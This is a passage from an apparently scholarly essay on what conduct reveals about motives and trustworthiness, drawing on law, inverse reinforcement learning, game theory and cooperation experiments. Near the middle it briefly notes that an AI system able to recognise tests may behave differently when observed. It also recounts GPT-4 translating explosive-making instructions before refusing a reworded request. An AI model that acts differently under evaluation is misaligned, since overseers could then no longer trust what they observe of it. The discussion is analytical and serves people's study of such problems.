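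Other areas of law pay less attention to people's private thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement on the back of a restaurant bill to sell his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable buyer to take him seriously. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay use such cases to argue that legal intent is "a normative tool for allocating responsibility" and not simply a report on someone's state of mind. Courts use it to decide which agreements bind people, who deserves blame and who should have guarded against a risk. They can attribute intent to a company, which has no mind of its own. Gervais and Nay think courts could likewise treat some conduct by AI systems as intentional for particular purposes, and hold the people or firms behind them responsible.

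This works well for contracts and companies. It fits criminal law less well, since Morissette's defence depended on what he really believed about the casings. Gervais and Nay could reply that criminal courts look for an actual state of mind because their purpose is to assign blame. That seems right, but it means that a court's purpose sometimes makes a private fact about the defendant matter.

### Past conduct as evidence

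American courts are also wary of the final step, inferring what a person did on a particular day from their character. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars the argument that someone probably did something because it fits their character. If Dan were on trial for one false expense claim, the prosecutor couldn't bring up an old theft to show that he is a thief by nature. But the rule allows evidence of other acts for different purposes, such as proving motive, intent, knowledge or the absence of a mistake.

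So the prosecutor might be able to use Dan's other ten errors. One slip in his own favour would be unremarkable, but eleven are hard to put down to accident. Lawyers call this reasoning the doctrine of chances. The classic example is the 1915 English trial of George Joseph Smith for murdering a wife who had drowned in her bath. The jury heard that two other women had drowned in their baths soon after marrying him. The argument is weaker against Dan than it was against Smith, because selective rechecking could also explain Dan's errors.

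Proving intent can be hard to distinguish from proving character. If a prosecutor uses an old drug sale to show that a man found with drugs intended to sell them, the jury may simply conclude that he is the sort of person who sells drugs. In *United States v. Gomez* (2014), a federal appeals court said that prosecutors must be able to explain how such evidence is relevant without relying on that conclusion. But jurors may often draw it anyway.

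Courts exclude a defendant's bad record mainly because jurors are likely to give it too much weight, not because character is irrelevant. Justice Robert Jackson gave this reason in *Michelson v. United States* (1948). Jurors might convict the defendant on weak evidence, or because they think he deserves punishment for something else. He might also have to defend his whole life when he came prepared to answer one charge. The essay experiments give some reason to share Jackson's concern, since the readers drew firm conclusions about people from evidence that did little to support those conclusions.

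Courts are more cautious about some inferences than others. Bond and DePaulo point out that American judges tell jurors to consider witnesses' demeanour when deciding whether to believe them, although demeanour is a poor guide to lying. But jurors also hear cross-examination and other evidence, which may expose a lie that nobody could have detected from demeanour.

### Why a trustor can use other rules

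A club choosing a treasurer doesn't have to follow Rule 404. A criminal court has to decide whether someone did a particular thing, and a wrong answer can send an innocent person to prison. The club wants to know what someone will do with its money, so it should ask whether a candidate tends to steal. It can also act on much weaker evidence. If the members think a candidate has a one in ten chance of emptying the reserve fund, they would be sensible to choose someone else, though no court could convict on those odds. Nobody has a right to be treasurer, and a rejected candidate loses little.

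Courts can consider a defendant's record and character more freely at sentencing than when deciding guilt. The judge does so partly to assess whether the defendant is likely to offend again.

The members have more reason to be as cautious as the courts when a refusal would seriously harm the candidate. One club that turns away a man with an old conviction for theft does him little harm, but if every employer in town does the same, he can't earn a living. The members could also overestimate how much they can learn from the conviction, since Hartshorne and May found that schoolchildren's honesty varied greatly from one kind of test to another. If the man stole from a shop at nineteen and has handled other people's money for the past twenty years, those years are probably better evidence of how he would treat the reserve fund.

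## Why the same behaviour fits many motives

Conduct reveals a motive only to the extent that other motives would have made that conduct less likely, which is why Carl's audited books reveal little about him. Psychologists and computer scientists have made this idea precise enough to ask how much even a perfect observer could learn about someone's motives from conduct.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

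Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat understanding other people as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. An observer starts with the actions and asks, for each goal the person might have, how likely someone with that goal would be to act that way. Bayes' rule combines the answer with how plausible each goal seemed beforehand:

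P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer finally scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose club members think it equally likely that their new treasurer cares about them and that she cares only about her reputation. At the annual meeting someone overpays her by £20, and she gives it back in front of everyone. Both kinds of treasurer would almost certainly do this, so the odds stay even, and they would stay even after a hundred such meetings. Later she finds £20 behind the clubroom sofa and puts it in the cash box, not knowing that a member can see her through the window. If a caring treasurer would do this with probability 0.9, and one who cared only about her reputation with probability 0.3, the probability that she cares rises to

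(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

A second find of the same kind would raise it to 0.9.

The result depends on which motives the members consider. Suppose they had also considered a sense of duty, thought it as likely beforehand as each of the other two motives, and expected a dutiful treasurer to return the unseen money with probability 0.9. The probability that she cares would then have risen only from 33 to 43 per cent. The probability that she acts from duty would also be 43 per cent, and seeing her return more unseen money would not help the members tell the two motives apart.

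Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed 16 participants animated dots, described as intelligent aliens, moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. They paused the animation partway and asked participants to rate how likely each goal was. In some mazes an unbroken wall forced the alien to go round, whichever goal it wanted. In others the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to one of the goals. If the alien ignored the gap and took the same path as it did round the unbroken wall, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal the short cut led to.

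The most successful model allowed for aliens that occasionally changed their minds, and its predictions correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.97. A crude rule that used only the alien's latest move did almost as well, at 0.96, because that move was usually sufficient evidence. The rule failed when the evidence lay earlier in the path.

Any path fits an endless number of goals, because the traveller could have wanted to visit each point along it. In another experiment, 23 participants watched an alien take one or more routes to a goal and then predicted its route from a new starting point. They were most confident that it wanted to stop at a particular place when it had made large detours through that place from several directions. The predictions of a model that allowed for such stops correlated with theirs at 0.96. The correlation was only 0.54 for the model with changes of mind,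 because an alien that keeps changing its mind could go anywhere next. Club members who find a new motive for everything their treasurer does will have the same trouble predicting her.

These experiments concern how people infer goals, not how often they are right about one another. The participants could see the whole maze and knew that the aliens had goals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to social goals, such as helping another agent up a hill or getting in its way. Inferring that someone wants to help is closer to inferring goodwill, but a person may help another up a hill in the hope of a favour later.

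### What a complete record of choices leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function formally specifies how much the agent values each outcome, and a policy specifies what it chooses in every situation. The methods usually assume that the agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

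*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains how economists have long inferred what people want in order to predict what they would do in new conditions. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that there is hardly any record of what Danes do when the tax is low. Economists used people's behaviour under the high tax to infer what they wanted from their cars, and then predicted what they would do under lower taxes. A club uses the same method when it asks why Ben is careful in order to predict what he would do with the reserve fund.

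Many reward functions fit any given policy, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as a basic problem with inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function fits if, in every situation, the agent's choice leads to at least as much total reward as any alternative. One that is zero everywhere always fits, because every choice then ties for best. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This narrows the choice, but people's real motives may not be the ones that make their choices look most clear-cut.

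Nobody would seriously suggest that Carl keeps honest books because he is indifferent to everything. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that a problem remains even when observers can rule out total indifference. They assume that the agent chooses better options more often than worse ones, in a known way, so that an indifferent agent would choose at random. The rewards that fit its behaviour are then exactly those of the form

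reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is how often the agent chooses option a in situation s, λ measures how random its choices are, and γ is the weight it gives to the future. The total reward the agent expects from situation s onwards is v(s), and E[v(s′)] is the average of v in the next situation. The observer can set v to anything. With ten situations and three options in each, the reward function contains 30 numbers, and the agent's behaviour leaves ten of them free.

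An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is acting for enjoyment now or for something it expects to gain later. A treasurer who stays late over the accounts may like the work, or she may hate it and hope to become club president.

Watching a treasurer for longer won't reveal whether she acts from affection or duty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) notes that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that there is often no need to identify one reward function, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome. Members who want the reserve fund left alone don't need to know which motive their treasurer has if either would lead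 her to protect it.

### The treasurer who always fails

All of this assumes that agents are reasonably good at getting what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what observers could learn without that assumption. They call whatever turns a person's wants into choices the "planner", which includes the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If the planner is p and the reward function, which represents the person's wants, is R, the person's policy is p(R). An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both p and R.

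Anna may keep honest books because she wants the club to thrive and chooses well. Or she may want to ruin it but choose so badly that whenever she looks for the most damaging thing to do, she picks the most helpful one. Formally, a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy. Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which turns any reward function into the policy p would produce for its negative. So −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and Anna would behave identically in every situation under either explanation. At least two other explanations also fit her behaviour.

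| What Anna wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A thriving club | Competently |
| A ruined club | She always achieves the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule, whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She does whatever she wants most at that moment |

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that appealing to simplicity doesn't settle whether the first explanation is right. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Two minus signs are enough to turn an explanation into its opposite, so the explanation that Anna wants to ruin the club is hardly more complicated than the one that she wants to help it. The last two explanations in the table are probably simpler than any realistic one, because they need little more than a description of what she does, while a realistic one also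 has to specify her biases and how strong each one is.

This argument isn't a complete proof, because it assumes a reasonable programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation was one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann also admit that their case for the complexity of realistic explanations is mostly qualitative. But their point about opposites is hard to rebut. The members could ask Anna what she wants, but her answer would be part of her behaviour too, and an Anna who gets everything backwards would say she loves the club.

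The problem matters to anyone who wants to do something for Anna, but not to someone who only wants to predict what she will do, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows her whole policy. Their concern was AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. A system that mistook R for −R would act to bring about the opposite of what people wanted. Likewise, if Anna wanted to ruin the club and the members thanked her by helping it thrive, they would make her miserable.

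### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone, but they don't conclude that people's wants are unknowable. These assumptions may also differ between cultures, since in one study Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

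Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that people tend to choose what is better for them and make mistakes at random. This assumption rules out the Anna who always fails, but it works badly for people whose mistakes lean in one direction, as Dan's may if he rechecks selectively. An observer who ignored that possibility would be too sure that Dan was after the money. People who disagree about his algorithmic intent may therefore really be disagreeing about how he makes mistakes.

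*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that the person is learning to choose well but may not do so at first. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring such a learner's preferences, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A club could reasonably make a similar assumption about a treasurer in her first year, whose early mistakes may reveal more about her inexperience than about her aims.

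### Varying the circumstances

If observers can assume that a person is roughly rational, they can learn much more about that person's motives by watching them in different circumstances. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguish ambiguity that a good choice of environments can remove from ambiguity that always remains. The second kind is mostly superficial. For example, doubling all of Anna's rewards, or adding the same amount to each, would not change what she prefers.

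Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different weights on the future, can reveal its rewards up to a constant. For example, if the treasurer stops staying late once the club abolishes the post of president, she was probably hoping to become president.

In Carl's case, a month without an audit would be very informative if he believed nobody was checking. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with AI systems. If a system can recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, a limited number of observations may not reveal its aims.

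No variety of circumstances would expose an Anna who wants to ruin the club, however, because she gets things backwards in all of them.

### Fixing the outcome in advance

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a more targeted way to vary the circumstances. On their simplest definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even though he knew he would. They note that a broader legal notion of intent also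 covers side effects that are almost certain.

The definition distinguishes Anna from Carl. If the auditor were certain to approve any accounts, Carl would have no reason to keep honest ones, but Anna would. If the members' money were certain to be safe whatever the books said, Anna might stop keeping them, but Carl would continue because of the auditor.

People often have several motives at once, which complicates the test. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax. Each benefit is worth 4 to her, and the donation costs her 5. If the people she wants to help were certain to get help anyway, she would still donate, because the other two benefits are worth 8. The same is true of each benefit, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that none was a reason for her donation. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that,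 if guaranteed, would make keeping the money at least as good as donating, and that contains nothing unnecessary. Any two of the three benefits form such a set, because the third alone isn't worth the cost, so all three count as intended. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but it doesn't count as intended because no such set needs it.

The full definition has a subjective version, which depends on what the agent believes and values, and a behavioural version, which requires only that the agent act differently when someone fixes the relevant outcomes in advance. An observer can therefore apply the behavioural version without knowing what the agent values. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree exactly if the agent meets two conditions. It must choose a policy that maximises its expected utility under every possible change to its situation, and it must prefer that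 policy to an alternative only when the policy does strictly better.

No human meets the first condition. It also assumes away the Anna who always fails, whose behaviour would otherwise suggest that she wanted the club to thrive. The theorem shows what observers can learn about an ideally rational agent, but they still have to decide how close a real agent comes to that ideal.

Without these conditions, the behavioural definition applies very widely. Ward and colleagues accept that it may attribute intent to anything that adapts when its situation changes. A thermostat leaves the heating off if the room is going to stay at 20 degrees anyway, so by this definition it intends to keep the room at 20 degrees. Ward and colleagues think the definition becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent, which leaves no sharp line between a thermostat and a person.

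It can also be hard to guarantee one outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. But the added sentence named the explosive in English, which may have helped the model detect what the text was about, or led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. People can be just as hard to test. A treasurer who learns that the club has insured its money might become careless because the money is safe, or because she is offended that the members thought they needed insurance.

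### When two motives predict the same conduct everywhere

Suppose one treasurer acts out of love for the members. Another feels nothing for them but has resolved to do exactly what a loving treasurer would do, and never fails. The two would act alike in every possible situation and say the same things about themselves. It is unclear whether any further fact would then make their motives different.

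Dennett holds that a thing really has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour in rich detail by assuming that it pursues its goals fairly rationally, given its beliefs. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. His view suggests that if two descriptions of a treasurer's desires predict equally well in every case, no deeper fact makes one of them right. Baker and colleagues present inverse planning as a precise version of intentional-stance reasoning.

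The intentional stance also gives a quick answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. Anyone who takes it assumes from the start that Anna is rational, so if she never fails to help the club, she can't count as wanting to ruin it. But this answer builds a normative assumption into the meaning of "want" without showing that anyone could have discovered that assumption by observation.

Other philosophers think of motives as inner causes. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. He thought a person acts for a reason only if the reason causes the action. In a related argument from 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation only because its designers had stored a suitable reply to everything anyone might say. Block thought the machine would not be intelligent, however well it talked, because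 of how it produced its replies. If motives are inner causes, the two treasurers have different motives even though they behave the same way. The second would also be lying whenever she told the members she loved them, whereas Dennett's view gives no reason to call her a liar.

Davidson's point is persuasive in ordinary cases, but in those cases the cause of an action usually affects what the person would do in other circumstances. If Anna acts from care, then when nobody is watching she will behave differently from someone who acts for the sake of reputation. But the imaginary treasurers would behave the same way in all circumstances. Real people would probably behave differently in some situations, if only because it is tiring to keep working out what love would require.

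If the two treasurers behaved the same way in every situation, a member who wanted only to predict them could ignore the difference. Their conduct would never reveal which was which, so someone who wanted to know would need evidence about what goes on inside them. People could still disagree about whether trust was fitting. Baier could object that the second treasurer has no goodwill, and Hawley could reply that she keeps her commitments as well as the first.

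### Dispositions are underdetermined too

Conduct doesn't settle a person's dispositions any more than it settles their motives, because a record covers only the circumstances that arose. Ben's record fits a disposition to leave the club's money alone, but it fits equally well a disposition to leave it alone until he can take more than £5,000 unseen. If he has never had that chance, both dispositions make his record equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them haven't changed after 360 months.

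Cao and colleagues' results depend on a similar condition. An observer can estimate an agent's policy by counting how often it chooses each option in each situation, but only if every situation keeps coming up, because there are no choices to count in a situation that has never occurred.

Most members would dismiss the second disposition as oddly specific. Its exception does make it less simple than the first, which is some reason to doubt it. But the members would be unwise to rely heavily on simplicity, because many people who would never take £20 might be tempted by a large enough sum.

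Economists face a similar choice between summarising past behaviour and inferring what people want. According to Rawat and Rust, summaries can predict the effects of some changes if the past contains enough relevant variation. When it doesn't, as with the Danish car tax, economists can infer preferences, but only by assuming that people are rational. A club can go by its treasurer's record if he has often been alone with large sums, but Ben's club has to rely partly on a guess about his motives.

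## What good conduct shows when the agent gains by looking trustworthy

Treasurers usually know that the members are judging them. An opportunist who hopes to control the reserve fund has good reason to keep honest books until he does, and until then his record may look exactly like an honest treasurer's. Economists and philosophers have asked how much observers can learn from good conduct when honest people and opportunists both have a reason to display it.

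### Twenty good acts

Suppose a club appoints Eva, whom nobody knows well. The members think there is a 70 per cent chance that she is committed, meaning here that she would handle their money honestly whether or not it paid, and a 30 per cent chance that she is an opportunist. She then handles money honestly 20 times. If an opportunist would behave well nine times in ten, the chance of 20 good acts in a row from an opportunist is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Eva is committed rises to

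0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.95

But a more patient opportunist would always behave well until the stakes rose. Since both kinds of treasurer would then produce the same record, the probability would stay at 0.7 even after 2,000 good acts.

The members probably don't know which sort of opportunist to worry about. The middle column of the table assumes that half of all opportunists slip one time in ten and the other half wait.

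| Good acts | All opportunists slip | Half slip, half wait | All opportunists wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

In the middle column, the first 20 acts rule out most of the careless opportunists, and the next 80 add very little. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about patient opportunists, and more of the same conduct can't reduce it.

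The difference matters when the members decide what to let Eva control. If an opportunist would certainly empty a £40,000 reserve fund, giving Eva access after 20 good acts means an expected loss of about £2,000 on the first assumption and £12,000 on the last, so two members who agree about everything Eva has done could still disagree sharply about whether to give her the password.

### Building trust in order to spend it

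Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) explains why an enemy might behave well for a long time. In his models, one person has to decide whether to trust another, whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. A friend gives accurate information because he wants the listener to do well. An enemy wants the listener to do badly, but he may also give accurate information when little is at stake, so that the listener will believe him when more is. At some point he gains more by deceiving the listener than by keeping his reputation.

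Suppose being treasurer is worth £500 a year to an opportunist, and each year there is a 90 per cent chance that the post will continue for another. The post is then worth 500 / (1 − 0.9), or £5,000, to her. If losing the post is the only penalty for stealing, she will steal when she can take more than £5,000. If the petty cash never reaches that amount, she could handle it honestly for thirty years, and her record would not distinguish her from an honest treasurer.

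The threshold also changes with her prospects. It falls to £500 if she learns that she must give up the post at the end of the year. This is roughly what happened with Trifonov, the merchant who kept the officer's money when the officer's posting ended.

A good record can put someone in a position where that record is no longer a useful guide to her conduct. People trust someone with more as her record grows, so a treasurer who has been honest with £1,000 for ten years is the obvious person to put in charge of £40,000. An opportunist may have stayed honest with the smaller sum while waiting for a larger one to steal.

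The members might try to raise the stakes in steps, so that they lose less if she turns out to be dishonest. This works badly if she expects the larger sums. If she has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the post each year, she gains more by waiting to steal whenever the amount within her reach will grow by more than about 11 per cent a year. Smaller or less predictable steps give her less reason to wait, but the last step is always a risk, because after it she has no larger sum to wait for.

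Sobel also presents his theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. An opportunist who wants to be believed has to provide accurate information or useful services in the meantime, and the club benefits from her honest bookkeeping. If the members can keep the stakes below the level at which she would cheat, they may never need to know whether she is an opportunist.

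Some evidence suggests that people behave worse when more money is involved. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied *Golden Balls*, a television game show in which two contestants each choose whether to share a jackpot or try to take it all. Contestants cooperated less when the stakes were larger. They met only once and had little reason to protect their reputation with each other, so the study doesn't show anyone behaving well to earn trust they could exploit later. It does suggest that people who are honest with small sums may not be honest with large ones.

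The division into committed people and opportunists is also too simple. In a model by the economist Harry Pei, every type of seller would gain by betraying the buyers, but some types find honest effort easier than others do. Real treasurers seem more like these sellers. The members then need to know how large a temptation Eva would resist, and they can infer only a lower limit from her record.

### When it pays to be a cooperator

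If opportunists can copy good conduct, it is unclear how anyone would gain by being different from them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier addressed this problem by comparing people who do whatever benefits them most on each occasion with people who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. He argued that the cooperators can do better, but only if people can partly read one another's dispositions.

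His argument concerns meetings between two people, in which exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u′ | What each gets if neither cooperates |
| u″ | What each gets if both cooperate (more than u′ but less than 1) |
| r | The share of cooperators in the population |
| p | The chance that two cooperators recognise each other and cooperate |
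| q | The chance that a cooperator who meets an opportunist fails to recognise him, is recognised, and so gets exploited |

Everyone can expect at least u′, apart from the gains and losses that recognition brings. A cooperator gains u″ − u′ when she and another cooperator recognise each other, and loses u′ when an opportunist exploits her. On average she gets

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

An opportunist gains 1 − u′ whenever he exploits a cooperator, so on average he gets

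u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The cooperator does better if the first total is larger than the second, which is true when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population are cooperators, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so cooperators must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall victim to an opportunist they meet. If only one person in ten is a cooperator, the ratio must be more than 11. The right-hand side is always more than 1, so being a cooperator is never advantageous if p and q are equal.

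One objection is that an agent would gain most by looking like a cooperator without being one. Gauthier's formula allows for this, since better disguises raise q, but it can't establish that disguises are poor enough for cooperators to do well. He also thought cooperators had a reason to get better at spotting opportunists, but opportunists have just as much reason to improve their disguises. And even if having the disposition benefits the agent, one could doubt that it is rational to act on it once the other person has cooperated, much as in the toxin puzzle.

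People can read strangers' dispositions to some extent. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, people guessed whether a stranger would split the money or try to take it all in a game like the one on *Golden Balls*. They took about three or four seconds to guess and were right more often than not.

But being right more often than not may be far from enough for Gauthier's argument. Suppose that people judge one another independently, and that everyone is right 54 per cent of the time, the average accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found for detecting lies. Then p is 0.54 × 0.54 and q is 0.46 × 0.54, so p/q is only about 1.17. Even if cooperation were worth 0.9 and non-cooperation only 0.1, the ratio would have to exceed 1.25 in a population divided equally. To reach a ratio of three, people would have to be right 75 per cent of the time. Strangers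 in laboratories detect lies much less accurately than that, but neighbours who have known each other for years might manage it, so Gauthier's argument seems more promising for small, close communities than for cities.

### Emotions that are hard to fake

Observers need signs that an opportunist can't easily copy. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. Writing about how AI companies show that their work benefits society, she argues that their stated principles can't signal ethical intent unless they go with ethical behaviour. Eva's assurances that she is honest likewise need honest behaviour to back them up.

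The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions are hard to fake. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a partner has a reason not to cheat even when nobody would find out. If others can see that she has such feelings, they will choose her as a partner, and she will gain from arrangements closed to a known opportunist. Love can work the same way. Someone planning to raise children has reason to avoid a partner who would leave for anyone better, and a person in love will ignore other offers.

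Frank also gave a reason to take a good record more seriously than Sobel's enemy would suggest. Behaving well for years in order to profit later takes patience, and people tend to overvalue immediate rewards. People restrained only by prudence will often give in to a small temptation they ought to resist, while those who would feel guilty have an immediate reason to resist. If Frank is right, many opportunists belong in the first column of the table of good acts, and a long clean record is good evidence of conscience. But the opportunists who do the most damage may be unusually patient.

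Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, report an objection to Frank's account of love. Evolution could have produced people who are sincerely in love today and leave tomorrow when a better offer comes along. Their feelings would be real and visible but a poor guide to what they will do. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that some emotional expressions are visible and hard to fake, but say researchers have yet to show this for love.

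### Cooperating without looking

Hoffman and colleagues proposed a different signal, which is agreeing to help without first asking how much work is involved. Someone who agrees at once to proofread a paper impresses people more than someone who first asks how many pages it has. The second person may do the work just as well this time, but asking suggests that they would have refused a longer paper.

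In their model, the envelope game, two players meet repeatedly. In each round the first player receives an envelope containing the size of the temptation to cheat, which is usually low but occasionally high. She can look inside before deciding whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether she looked and what she did, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

In the earlier example, keeping the treasurer's post is worth £5,000 to Eva. Suppose she could make £2,000 by stealing in four years out of five, and £10,000 in the fifth. To find out which kind of year it is, she has to ask questions that the members will notice.

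If the members dismiss her only for theft, she will look, and in a £10,000 year she will steal, because £10,000 is more than the post is worth. If they dismiss her for looking, then once she has looked she may as well steal whatever she finds. On average that would be 0.8 × £2,000 + 0.2 × £10,000, or £3,600, which is less than the £5,000 the post is worth, so she does better not to look and to stay honest. In general, cooperation can last without looking if the relationship is worth more than the average temptation, but if the person looks, it can last only if the relationship is worth more than the largest temptation.

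The members benefit too. If an honest year is worth £1,000 to them and a theft costs them £10,000, a treasurer who steals only in the tempting years loses them £1,200 a year on average, so they would be better off without her.

The members can have good reason to dismiss someone who has looked but stolen nothing. Hoffman and colleagues show that if there is even a small chance that the first player will look, the second does better to pay attention to whether they do. In their simulations, where successful strategies spread through learning or evolution, not looking often became established without anyone having reasoned it out. But some simulations ended with everybody cheating and nobody trusting, so the model explains how the habit of not looking can survive but doesn't show that it must arise.

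The model depends on people being unable to look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues think this is more realistic than Frank's assumption that being in love today rules out leaving tomorrow, because people often give themselves away by hesitating or asking questions. That seems right about a colleague who asks how long a paper is, but less plausible for a treasurer, who can study the bank's security at home without being noticed.

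Calculation does not always matter, either. In the model, there is no reason to mind how carefully a business partner calculates if he could never gain enough from cheating to make up for losing the partnership.

### Experiments on uncalculating help

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested these ideas in two experiments. In one, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. In the other, the experimenters measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who did so won more trust and behaved in a more trustworthy way.

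In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the first experiment with 1,306 pairs of people. The first player in each pair had 10p and could use some of it to help the victim of an unfair exchange. Helping would cost between nothing and 10p, and the first player could check the exact amount, which was always 5p. The second player then decided how much of another 10p to send to the first. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the first player decided how much to return.

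When their partners couldn't see whether they checked, 78 per cent of participants did, compared with 69 per cent when their partners could see. People evidently expected checking to look bad, and some of them refrained from it for the sake of appearances. If being watched made nobody more likely to check, nearly a third of those who didn't check in front of their partners would have checked in private.

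In a second experiment, participants could punish the person who had behaved unfairly. The table shows the average share of the money that observers sent to people who had helped or punished, and the share those people returned.

| | Didn't check the cost | Checked the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to helpers | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Returned by helpers | 48.7% | 43.5% |
| Sent to punishers | 48.8% | 51.5% |
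| Returned by punishers | 46.1% | 43.8% |

Helpers who hadn't checked the cost returned significantly more, but the signal was weak. If the amounts followed a bell curve, someone who always chose a helper who hadn't checked over one who had would pick the more generous of the two only about 57 per cent of the time. Observers made little use of the signal, since the small difference in what they sent the two kinds of helper wasn't statistically significant. Among participants who had understood the rules especially well, that difference was larger, at 68.3 against 62.7 per cent, and just reached significance. Punishers who had checked and those who hadn't did not differ significantly in what they returned or in what observers sent them.

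FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the original study and marks it as a failure. That attempt was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which successfully repeated 14 of 26 online experiments. The project tested only one result from each paper, so the failure doesn't count against everything Jordan and colleagues found. Together with Engeler and Raihani's results, the failure suggests that people do avoid looking calculating but gain less trust by it than the first experiments implied.

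### Whether observers are reading motives or dispositions

Someone who helps without checking the cost may be kind or dutiful, or may just not care about 10p. In each case, she would have helped at any cost she thought possible. Helping without checking reveals this disposition better than an ordinary good deed does, because an ordinary good deed shows only what a person does at one cost. Someone who agrees without checking may still refuse if the cost turns out to be far higher than she imagined.

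Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless say their theory explains why people care about motives. One of their examples is a politician who opposed gay marriage until it became popular. Gay rights activists will distrust him, and so will women's rights activists, even if he has always supported their cause. His change of position suggests that he acts for votes, so he may abandon any cause that loses them. The women's rights activists infer a motive from his conduct on one issue and use it to predict his disposition on another. The members do much the same when they ask why Ben is careful.

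On this account, people attend to motives because doing so helps them choose reliable partners. They could have begun caring about motives for that reason and now care about them for their own sake, not only to predict behavior. Hoffman and colleagues similarly argue that their model allows for authentic altruists, who help others without expecting any reward even though their reputation for helping may benefit them. In the games where players had no future dealings to think about, they still punished a chosen injury far more than an accidental one, which suggests that many people do care about motives for their own sake.

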